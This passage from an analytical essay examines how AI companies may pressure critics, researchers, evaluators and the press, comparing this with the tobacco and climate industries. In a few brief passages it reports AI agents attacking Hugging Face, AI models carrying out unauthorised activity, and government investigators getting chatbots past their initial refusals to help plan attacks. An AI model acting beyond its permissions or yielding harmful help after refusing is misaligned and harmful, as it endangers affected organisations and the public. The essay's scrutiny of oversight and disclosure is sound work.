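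It is also weak evidence that the campaign deterred anyone. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and said on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he criticised AI super PACs in his campaign. An unnamed person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another attack on this scale.

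But these reports cover only politicians who kept going. A better test would be to count the AI safety bills that legislators sponsored before and after November 2025, and compare those who planned to run for Congress with those who didn't. If Leading the Future deterred people, sponsorship should have fallen more among those who planned to run, because they had more to fear from a campaign like the one against Bores.

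Spending to defeat a legislator may limit research on AI, but only indirectly. Leading the Future didn't stop anyone from testing an AI product or publishing the results, and New York voters could read the same research after the primary as before it. But laws such as SB 53 require companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their models, so if legislators are afraid to pass them, researchers may have less evidence to work from. In the four-stage model described earlier, that would reduce the number of harms anyone studies, even if no one threatened a researcher.

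### Publicity about who funds the critics

Herman and Chomsky counted advertisements and corporate-funded monitoring groups that attack the press as indirect flak. Leading the Future's advertisements fit that description poorly because they attacked a candidate. According to The Decoder, the group came closer to indirect flak when it described its opponents to the public as a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

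OpenAI's public remarks about Encode and similar groups were more specific. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said they "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". It is fair to ask who funds these groups, since a funder can influence what a group investigates and which results it publicises. But knowing who funds a group doesn't show whether its findings are true. If Musk had funded all of *The OpenAI Files*, readers would have reason to check it more carefully, but OpenAI would still have to say which parts were wrong.

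Remarks like these could affect coverage without any legal threat. A reporter who quotes Encode may feel obliged to add that OpenAI suspects it of having a hidden backer, or may call someone else instead. But these remarks were part of a dispute over particular groups, and O'Leary didn't attack the journalists who quoted them. Accuracy in Media, by contrast, spent years organising complaints about news coverage.

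A dispute over funding can also draw news coverage away from the original criticism. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the public gets "a story about the subpoenas" instead of one about OpenAI's restructuring. The foundation wanted to discuss what share of the new company the nonprofit would receive and who would govern it. Bell said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

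### Critics in a divided industry

In the Bores race, one AI company's money helped pay for the defence of a legislator whom another AI company's president was paying to defeat. This would be hard to explain if AI companies shared one political interest. The division is compatible with the propaganda model, in which the filters weaken when elites disagree. But it counts against the strong claim about flak, because a critic of one company may find a wealthy ally in another.

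Division among AI companies also produces flak. OpenAI's stated reason for pursuing the nonprofits was that a rival might be using them, a suspicion that would make much less sense if no one in the industry had reason to fund criticism of a competitor. Kovacevich told Fortune that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for AI legislation. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". Small groups can be caught in disputes between the companies, as The Midas Project was, even if none of the companies has funded them.

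Companies can also change sides. Politico reported that by June 2026 OpenAI was supporting stronger safety measures in the states and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, claimed that pressure from its super PACs had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the group. Critics who have a company's support only because of its dispute with another company may lose that support when the dispute is settled.

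Rivalry is also unlikely to help all critics equally. Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors disagree about how governments should regulate advanced models, so each side has reason to publicise evidence that supports its position. Neither gains much from a finding that embarrasses every developer, such as a fault that all their chatbots share. Anthropic also has no obvious reason to publicise a serious fault in its own products. A resident who objects to Flock's cameras can't expect help from either side.

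Researchers could test this model. If disagreement among companies protects critics, findings that hurt one developer and help another should get more coverage than equally serious findings that hurt them all. The comparison would have to account for reporters' interest in conflicts between rivals, which could produce the same pattern even if no company had ever threatened a critic.

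## Other reasons findings go unreported, and what press coverage shows

A finding can go unreported even if no company threatens anyone. The employee who made it may have promised to keep quiet, or the newspaper that received it may have nobody who can understand it. Supporting the strong claim about flak requires evidence that threats and lawsuits suppress more findings than these obstacles do.

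### Contracts that bind employees

Employees often learn of a fault before anyone outside the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares in its profits that they had already earned. Those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he risked losing about 85% of his family's net worth.

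Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Less than two weeks later, a group that included Kokotajlo published an open letter accusing AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, as The Verge reported in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The timing is weak evidence that the contract had kept some of them quiet, because Kokotajlo had never signed it and the scandal over the exit terms gave the others a new reason to speak.

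OpenAI's change of policy did little for people who still worked there and needed permission to publish. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 and complained of growing limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative results from its own economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. The report linked at least two departures to the dispute, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

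Employees who ignore such limits can lose their jobs. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. Both had worked on safety. It wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets or punishing criticism. One test would be whether the company also dismisses people who leak flattering news.

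Some employees speak publicly anyway. In a single week in early 2026, one OpenAI researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times, and an engineer posted publicly about feeling an "existential threat" from AI. KFGO radio's summary of that week also includes a safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

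A later threat to enforce the contract against a critic would be flak, but the contract itself isn't. To separate the two, a researcher could count public criticism by people who had left OpenAI before May 2024 and see whether it rose after the company released them from the contract. Former employees of companies that kept their terms in force would be the comparison group, as firms in other states were for Holstead and colleagues. If criticism rose only among the people OpenAI released, the contract had probably kept them quiet. If it didn't rise, they may have had little to add, or may have feared a lawsuit or the loss of future work.

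### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Until recently they usually tested only the final version, shortly before its launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the research group Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. No outsider was testing at those earlier stages, so there were no outside findings to suppress.

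Anthropic and OpenAI widened access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic said it can't publish all the evidence itself because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

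The first results, published on 5 November, show how much a company can remove without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

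Members of the British parliament then asked about the missing evidence. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to give them the evidence because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

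These redactions mean readers have to take much of the evidence on trust, but a wish to hide bad news doesn't explain them well, because the conclusions that remained were uncomfortable for Anthropic. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

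OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo and Transluce have published enough about their terms to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| Who publishes | What the company may keep out | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the redacted material |
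| Apollo Research, on OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce, on OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and every result about models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

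The ban on publishing results about internal models is the strictest of these terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one internal model during their six weeks at the company, but the public report can cover only released models. They can report a serious fault in the internal model in full to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

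*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from Apollo's agreement that forbid it to publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not what an employee had told the evaluators.

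OpenAI can also ask evaluators to postpone publication, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers under "responsible disclosure periods". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored a warning, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. If OpenAI asks for longer delays on embarrassing findings than on equally dangerous but less embarrassing ones, safety isn't its only reason for the delay.

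Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. The company said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Apollo did secure the right to explain its restrictions publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

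Evaluators may also hold back without an order from the company. METR admitted this after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact non-public information, or leave before approving any for publication without readers knowing it had taken part. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships had affected which redactions it challenged. It said it had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

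Leaving out a weak accusation is good practice, so some of this restraint probably improved the report. Not every redaction matters, either. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the group had removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the removals had not affected the conclusions or tone. But METR's caution about relationships closely resembles the behaviour Herman and Chomsky expected of reporters who depend on official sources.

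These terms aren't flak in themselves, but cutting an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report would be. Anthropic didn't cut METR's access after a critical review in May 2026, which agreed with the conclusion of an Anthropic risk report but called the evidence for it inadequate (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. To learn whether this is typical, researchers would have to compare evaluators' access after favourable and unfavourable reports. The OpenAI board committee that receives Transluce's full report could also check whether the company removed unfavourable passages more often than favourable ones.

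### Who pays researchers and newsrooms

Industry money can affect research before there are any findings for a company to object to. A researcher funded by an AI company may choose questions that interest the company or avoid ones that would embarrass it. Lack of money, the main complaint in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's 2025 survey, can stop the work altogether.

The evaluators have tried to limit this influence. Donations fund METR, though AI companies have given it access to models and the usage credits to run them. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the company, but Transluce still has to persuade OpenAI to provide the broader access planned for 2027. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement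 looked much like contract work. Mowshowitz also passed on a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence of independence.

Company funding and attacks on critics should have different effects on which findings get published. If funding is the problem, researchers funded by a company should publish fewer critical findings about it than other researchers do, but just as many about its rivals. Fear of a company that often sues should discourage researchers whether or not it funds them. The comparison would have to account for companies choosing to fund people who already liked their products.

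News organisations have a financial interest too. Since 2023 OpenAI has signed deals to use material from publishers including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media and Condé Nast. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. An editor might hesitate to offend a customer that large. The New York Times has the opposite interest because it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023.

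These deals haven't prevented hostile coverage. WIRED, which Condé Nast owns, reported on OpenAI's economists, and The Verge, a Vox Media publication, revealed many details of OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that The Atlantic published an essay in October 2026 in which an OpenAI employee resigned and called the company's path "unacceptable". These examples show that the deals don't simply buy silence, but readers can't see the stories that editors chose not to pursue.

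Because the deals began on different dates, researchers could measure their effect by comparing how often each outlet reported harm linked to OpenAI before and after its deal, using its coverage of AI companies with no deal as a baseline. If licensing money matters, coverage should soften only for the paying company and only at outlets that signed. A legal threat should affect coverage when the letter arrives, including at outlets without a deal. The car recall study makes an effect of licensing money plausible, but a publisher whose articles OpenAI already uses under a multiyear contract may feel safer than one that must win back an advertiser every month.

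### Whom reporters quote and what they understand

Reporters may also miss harm because they get so much of their material from companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the individual sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as in universities and six times as many as in government.

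In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho looked more directly at harm by coding the topics, risks and benefits in articles that five major newspapers published from 2009 to 2018. The newspapers mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. The first result is what one would expect if pressure kept harms out of the news, but the second is not, because legal caution should make accusations vaguer.

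Both studies describe the news before ChatGPT's release in 2022, when most readers had never knowingly used a chatbot. They are good evidence that companies once supplied much of the AI news, but they don't reliably show how often harm appears in it today. A newer analysis should also separate harm that has happened from predictions, because a newspaper could publish many articles about AI taking people's jobs and none about a faulty program that stops people's benefits.

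If reporters leave a harm uncovered because they depend on company sources, they would probably cover it once a regulator or university announces it, even if the company often sues. If they leave it uncovered because they fear the company, some newspapers would probably avoid the story even with an official report to quote. American law generally protects fair reports of official proceedings, which reduces the legal risk of repeating such a report, so the comparison works best for harms that official and unofficial sources describe in similar detail.

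Many newsrooms also lack people with time to investigate. The Pew Research Center estimated that American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. These figures aren't specific to AI reporting, but a smaller newsroom can spare fewer people to learn a technical subject. Republik's investigation of Palantir took a year, and reporters can easily misread technical data, as some did when they overstated the number of Flock's cameras.

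A shortage of specialists should reduce coverage of every technically difficult subject, whether or not companies send legal letters. Flak should reduce coverage of particular companies, even when the story is simple enough for any reporter. The two can also work together, because a reporter who doesn't understand a statistical test can't tell whether a company's objection to it is sound. That reporter may drop an accurate story after a letter that a specialist would have answered quickly.

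### The damaging news of 2026

Plenty of damaging news about AI appeared in 2026, often because a company released it. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its AI models, according to Ruberry.

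Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had overlooked this risk in an earlier safety report. Anthropic therefore raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among its most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without a working biological filter. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

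In November, more bad news came from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the office's investigators obtained information that could help plan hypothetical attacks, although the chatbots had at first refused. The result shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how much more an attacker would learn from a chatbot than from a search engine.

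All this is hard to reconcile with the strong claim about flak. Several of these findings embarrassed large companies with good lawyers and still became international news. But much of the news came from the companies or from a government agency. This fits Herman and Chomsky's argument about official sources, because a reporter can quote a company's admission with little legal risk and without testing the product. The coverage shows less about what happens to a graduate student or a small charity with the same finding. A company would also gain little by threatening to sue the Government Accountability Office or close its account, whereas Reid Southen lost access to Midjourney.

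Companies also choose much of what they disclose. OpenAI could hardly have expected 100 organisations to keep its warnings secret, so its disclosure of them is weak evidence of openness. Anthropic's disclosure of its missing filters is better evidence, because few outsiders could have noticed the problem. Neither company's disclosures reveal harms it doesn't look for, such as a hiring tool that rejects good applicants.

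The amount of coverage can't show how much is missing either. Suppose researchers publish 40 critical findings one year and 60 the next, as more people start using AI, but would have published 80 in the second year without legal threats. Published findings rose by half, even though threats kept a quarter of the second year's findings from being published. Counting articles is even more misleading, because fifty newspapers may report the same disclosure.

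Many lists of known AI incidents depend on the press. The AI Incident Database, for example, a public collection of harms and near misses, draws largely on news reports, so it can't show what share of incidents reporters missed.

The companies' own disclosures are a better starting point for a study like the one on car recalls, because they can include incidents that no reporter knew about. Researchers could compare coverage of these incidents between newspapers that have received legal threats from the company and those that haven't, and between newspapers that sell it their articles and those that don't. They would still need court files and regulators' records for the incidents that companies left out.

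## How the pressure differs from that of tobacco and other industries

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published damaging facts about their own products, whereas the tobacco companies of the 1990s fought to keep such facts private. The tobacco companies' disputes with two American television networks are among the best-documented cases of corporate pressure on the news.

### Philip Morris and ABC

On 28 February 1994 ABC's programme *Day One* reported that cigarette companies controlled how much nicotine their products contained. To make cheap filler, the companies soaked and pressed tobacco stalks and stems, which removed the nicotine along with the flavour, and then put much of the nicotine back. They said this was for taste, but ABC suggested it was to keep people smoking.

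Philip Morris sued a month later. It sought $5 billion in compensation and $5 billion in punitive damages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Philip Morris files $10 billion libel suit* (1994). After 17 months ABC apologised on air and agreed to pay legal fees of a reported $15 million. Philip Morris then bought about 700 full-page advertisements reading "Apology accepted".

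The broadcast had real faults, as Shepard (1995) explained in *Up in Smoke*. ABC asked a scientist at another company, R.J. Reynolds, why the company was "artificially spiking" cigarettes, which implied that companies added more nicotine than tobacco naturally contains. Philip Morris said its reconstituted tobacco contained about 75% of the natural nicotine level. ABC also left out answers in which its anonymous source, a former Reynolds manager, denied that companies were boosting nicotine.

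ABC apologised only for reporting that Philip Morris added significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources, a claim the programme had implied but never stated. It didn't retract its main finding, and the industry didn't dispute that companies removed nicotine and put it back. Few newspapers printed the apology in full, so many readers probably thought ABC had withdrawn the whole story.

ABC's outside lawyers reportedly gave it a 65% chance of winning. With $10 billion at stake, a 35% chance of losing would worry most companies, even if a jury was unlikely to award the full amount. ABC's parent company was also about to be sold to Disney.

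Even so, many people, including lawyers for Philip Morris, believed the broadcast had strengthened the federal government's drive to regulate tobacco as a drug. But ABC stopped selling transcripts and forbade the producer and the reporter to defend their work. The settlement also kept other evidence from the public. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABC-Philip Morris Libel Suit Still Smolders* reported that a judge ordered the return of thousands of pages of sealed company documents, which might have become public at a trial.

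### CBS and Jeffrey Wigand

CBS dropped a tobacco story less than three months after ABC settled, although nobody had sued CBS. Its programme *60 Minutes* had interviewed Jeffrey Wigand, a former research director at Brown & Williamson, who alleged that the tobacco company had knowingly used a cancer-causing flavouring in pipe tobacco.

Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement. In early November 1995 CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for "tortious interference", which here meant persuading Wigand to break that contract. Unlike libel, this claim doesn't require the story to be false. The New York Law Journal noted that there was apparently no reported case of a news organisation being sued on this claim alone for something it published.

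CBS had some reason to worry. Shepard's *Fighting Back* (1996) reports that the network had paid Wigand $12,000 to advise on an earlier story and promised to protect him financially if the company sued him for libel. A court might have treated either as an inducement to talk. Several executives involved in the decision also stood to profit from CBS's pending merger with Westinghouse, including Kaden, who would receive nearly $1.2 million. CBS said the merger had played no part. The correspondent, Mike Wallace, said in PBS's *Mike Wallace Reflects on the 60 Minutes Tobacco Story Controversy* that the only reason for the decision was "pure and simple, money".

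This is good evidence of the deterrence that Herman and Chomsky described, because the journalists said that fear of a lawsuit had stopped the broadcast. But the allegations didn't stay secret for long, because the New York Daily News published them from a leaked transcript on 17 November. The CBS producer, Lowell Bergman, had expected to spend at least another month checking them, so the public probably learned of them sooner than if Kaden had not intervened, though they had been checked less thoroughly.

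CBS broadcast the Wigand interview in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published testimony in which he repeated many of the charges, as 60 Minutes told its viewers. Most abandoned stories have no leaked transcript and no second source under oath. Brown & Williamson also sued Wigand for speaking out.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Fossil fuel companies and their allies pooled their money to dispute climate science. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces their main American group, the Global Climate Coalition, from its founding in 1989 to its end in 2001. It grew from 16 organisations to 79 at its peak. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries supplied about 45% of its members on average. Its recorded spending was $8.3 million, a little over half of what ABC reportedly paid in legal fees over one story.

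In 1996 the coalition attacked a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report had found "a discernible human influence on global climate". According to Physics Today, the coalition's nine-page analysis accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" because expressions of doubt had been removed from one chapter after a draft went out for discussion. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist, repeated the accusation in The Wall Street Journal and held the chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, responsible.

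The complaint was specific. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, found that the written rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after governments had accepted a chapter. But reviewers had asked for the changes, a senior IPCC official had authorised them, and no member government supported the complaint. Seitz had not attended the meetings or contacted Santer before publishing. Schneider was not neutral, since he had signed Santer's public reply.

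The chapter stayed in the report, and in July 1996 the American government quoted the report when it announced support for binding limits on emissions. Santer spent most of a summer answering the charges instead of doing research.

### The maker of Splenda and Susan Schiffman

In 2023 Susan Schiffman, a professor at North Carolina State University, co-wrote a paper on sucralose, the sweetener in Splenda. It reported that sucralose-6-acetate, an impurity found in sucralose, damaged DNA in laboratory tests. Schiffman then discussed the results in a press release and a television interview, in which she said a single packet of Splenda was too much. TC Heartland, which makes Splenda, sued her for defamation over both.

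Chief District Judge Eagles (2026) dismissed the case on 22 June 2026 in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Eagles followed earlier rulings that protect scientific conclusions from libel claims when the data aren't fraudulent, the researchers describe their data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. Accurate summaries for the public get the same protection, at least outside advertising.

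The reason is that scientific conclusions are always provisional. Other researchers can repeat an experiment or challenge its design, whereas judges are "ill-equipped to undertake to referee such controversies", according to an earlier ruling that Eagles quoted. Eagles added that a trial "would make any sensible scientist question whether to conduct such research at all".

Judge Eagles did not rule that Splenda is dangerous. Retraction Watch's *Judge dismisses Splenda lawsuit, says courts wrong place for research debate* reports that Schiffman's team tested sucralose from another supplier, and that TC Heartland says its own tests find none of the impurity in Splenda. A university panel also found that Schiffman should have reported negative results from one set of tests, though it cleared her of research misconduct. The journal's publisher is investigating the paper but won't say why.

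TC Heartland's *Redacted Amended Complaint* (2025) claims that misleading descriptions of the tests came to light only through the lawsuit's demands for evidence. If so, the suit uncovered something an ordinary rebuttal would have missed. But as Eagles pointed out, the company could have run and published its own tests. It still spent nearly three years pursuing a scientist over summaries that matched her paper.

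Schiffman's claims against TC Heartland failed too. Eagles held that the company was free to call the paper "not sound science", and that Schiffman had no evidence that it sued to silence her, although the record would make anyone suspicious. The company plans to appeal. In August 2026 another federal judge ruled for scientists whom a talc company had sued over a study of asbestos, according to *Judge Grants Summary Judgment To Asbestos-Talc Study Authors On Trade Libel Claim* (Mealey's, 2026).

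Someone who publishes an accurate account of an AI test could use the same argument against a libel claim. That argument would help much less against a claim like X's, which was about how the Center for Countering Digital Hate got its data.

### A review of three industries

Famous cases can't show which tactics are common. The broadest survey of these tactics is *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces* (2024), a scoping review, which maps what people have published on a subject without estimating the size of an effect. Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues searched six databases for work published since 2000, then added news articles, blogs and reports. Two people independently classified each incident in the resulting 64 sources.

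| Tactic | Sources that describe it |
|---|---|
| Publicly discrediting people or their work | 32 |
| Legal threats or lawsuits | 14 |
| Surveillance | 10 |
| Complaints to governments or other authorities | 9 |
| Freedom of information requests | 8 |
| Complaints to the critics or their employers | 6 |
| Violence or threats of it | 6 |
| Bribery | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 |
| Burglary | 1 |

These figures count sources, not incidents, so they don't show how often companies use each tactic. Companies also may not have been responsible in every case. The reviewers could often trace public attacks and lawsuits to companies or groups linked to them, but they could not identify who was behind the violence, cyberattacks or burglary. Forty of the sources cover tobacco and only six cover alcohol, perhaps because fewer people have studied the alcohol industry.

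The review found that intimidation had a chilling effect. People spent time and money defending themselves, co-authors took their names off papers for fear of lawsuits, and some campaigners switched to measures that were less effective but also less threatening to the industry. Regulation often passed anyway, but late. But more than a third of the sources contained no information about effects, and the evidence can't show how much work would have appeared without the pressure.

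Most people in these sources fought back or carried on, and only two sources mentioned anyone leaving a job. Evans-Reeves and colleagues warn against taking this at face value, because earlier interviews had found people driven out of tobacco control. For *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023) interviewed 29 people in tobacco control and heard of legal threats, media attacks and death threats.

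### What internal documents revealed

Researchers know more about tobacco companies' intentions because lawsuits in the late 1990s made many internal papers public. According to Evans-Reeves and colleagues, Philip Morris described "a state of war" with anti-smoking campaigners in its documents. The company planned to gather more information about its opponents, befriend the moderate groups, reduce the movement's funding and damage the credibility of its leaders. Researchers could compare these plans with what campaigners said had happened to them.

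The Global Climate Coalition publicly disputed climate science, but its own experts had advised in 1995 that the effect of carbon emissions "is well established and cannot be denied". The advice came to light in court documents, according to Newser's *Industry Muffled Own Scientists on Warming*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times. The coalition's public doubts therefore went further than its private ones, though that doesn't make every criticism of Santer insincere.

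Few archives of AI companies' internal documents are comparable to the tobacco industry's. Judge Breyer had to infer X's motive from its complaint, and outsiders still have only OpenAI's public explanation for most of its subpoenas to nonprofits. The tobacco industry may look more calculating partly because researchers have read its plans. Future lawsuits could show that AI companies made similar plans, or that they mostly acted without any.

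### AI and the earlier industries compared

Six differences could make flak more or less effective against critics of AI.

| | Earlier industries | AI | Expected effect on flak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the product | Anyone could buy cigarettes or sucralose | Companies can close accounts and restrict data | Stronger |
| How long a finding stays current | Often decades | Sometimes only until the next version | Stronger when it causes delay |
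| Cost of repeating a test | Often needs a laboratory | Very low for public chatbots, high for many other systems | Weaker for chatbots |
| Companies' openness about dangers | They often disputed or hid them | Some companies publish them | Weaker for those dangers |
| Unity of the industry | Companies often acted together | Major companies oppose each other politically | Weaker for critics with a powerful ally |
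| Control over the distribution of news | Mostly indirect | Some companies run social networks or search engines | Possibly stronger |

TC Heartland couldn't stop Schiffman's team from buying sucralose from a chemical supplier, but Midjourney could close Reid Southen's account, and AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project after Facebook objected. These cases are good evidence that control over access makes pressure more effective, because a company can use that control without going to court. The difference between industries is smaller for secrets inside a company, since ABC and CBS also depended on former employees for their tobacco reporting. The difference disappears for AI models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw copies it doesn't control.

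Delaying a finding does more harm when the product changes quickly. Tobacco companies had used reconstituted tobacco since the 1960s, so a report on it would have been nearly as useful a year later. A three-month delay wastes about 1% of a finding's useful life if the finding stays relevant for 20 years, and 25% if the company replaces the product after a year. But rapid change also gives a company less reason to sue, because a ruling three years later may concern a product that nobody uses any more. Short delays, such as the postponements that OpenAI can request from its outside evaluators, are therefore a bigger worry for AI than long lawsuits.

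Public chatbots are cheap to test, which helps their critics. Anyone who doubts a result can usually try the same question, so silencing one tester achieves little if others can find the same fault. The outside studies that Longpre and colleagues cited support this, since they went ahead despite restrictive terms of service. A repeat test may still give a different result, because the chatbot's answers vary or the company has changed it. The advantage hardly applies to systems such as COMPAS, which nobody can test by opening an account.

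AI companies have been more open about danger than tobacco companies were. Wigand accused Brown & Williamson's chief executive of lying to Congress by testifying that nicotine wasn't addictive, whereas Anthropic announced that it had left its biological weapons filters off. Such admissions weaken the pressure on critics, but only over the dangers that companies choose to study and disclose.

AI companies are more divided than the tobacco companies or the industries behind the Global Climate Coalition were. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris both sued ABC and settled at the same time, and the coalition represented several industries. In AI, rival political funds have given some critics wealthy allies, though nobody has shown that this affects which research gets published. Leading the Future, a fund backed by part of the AI industry, has raised at least $75 million, about nine times the coalition's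 recorded spending before adjusting for inflation, but it spends the money on elections rather than on attacking scientists.

Tobacco had some influence over the news through ownership, since the company that controlled CBS before the Westinghouse merger also owned the cigarette maker Lorillard. But Google, Meta and X decide directly which articles and posts many people see. They could show a damaging story to fewer people without contacting its author, who might never find out. X's closure of Travis Brown's account shows that a platform can cut off a critic, but it isn't evidence that any company hides news about its AI products. Researchers could look for this by comparing how high Google and rival search engines rank the same articles critical of Google.

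These differences suggest that AI companies will find it harder than tobacco companies did to hide a fault in a product when that product is a public chatbot, but easier to obstruct research that depends on their data.

### Whether AI companies copy tobacco's methods

The best-known version of the tobacco comparison is about money more than threats. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies influence universities with strategies similar to the tobacco industry's. They worried that governments rely on academics for advice about AI while companies fund many of the same academics. They argued that this funding distorts research whatever the companies intend, and did not accuse the companies of deliberately buying researchers.

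The New Statesman reported that some researchers welcomed the paper's analogy, while academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The Abdallas did not allege a secret plan, so the objection is unfair if that is what it means. But the paper's evidence is limited. It found that 58% of the AI ethics academics it surveyed were looking to large technology companies for money, which shows a possible conflict of interest but not how many of them changed their research.

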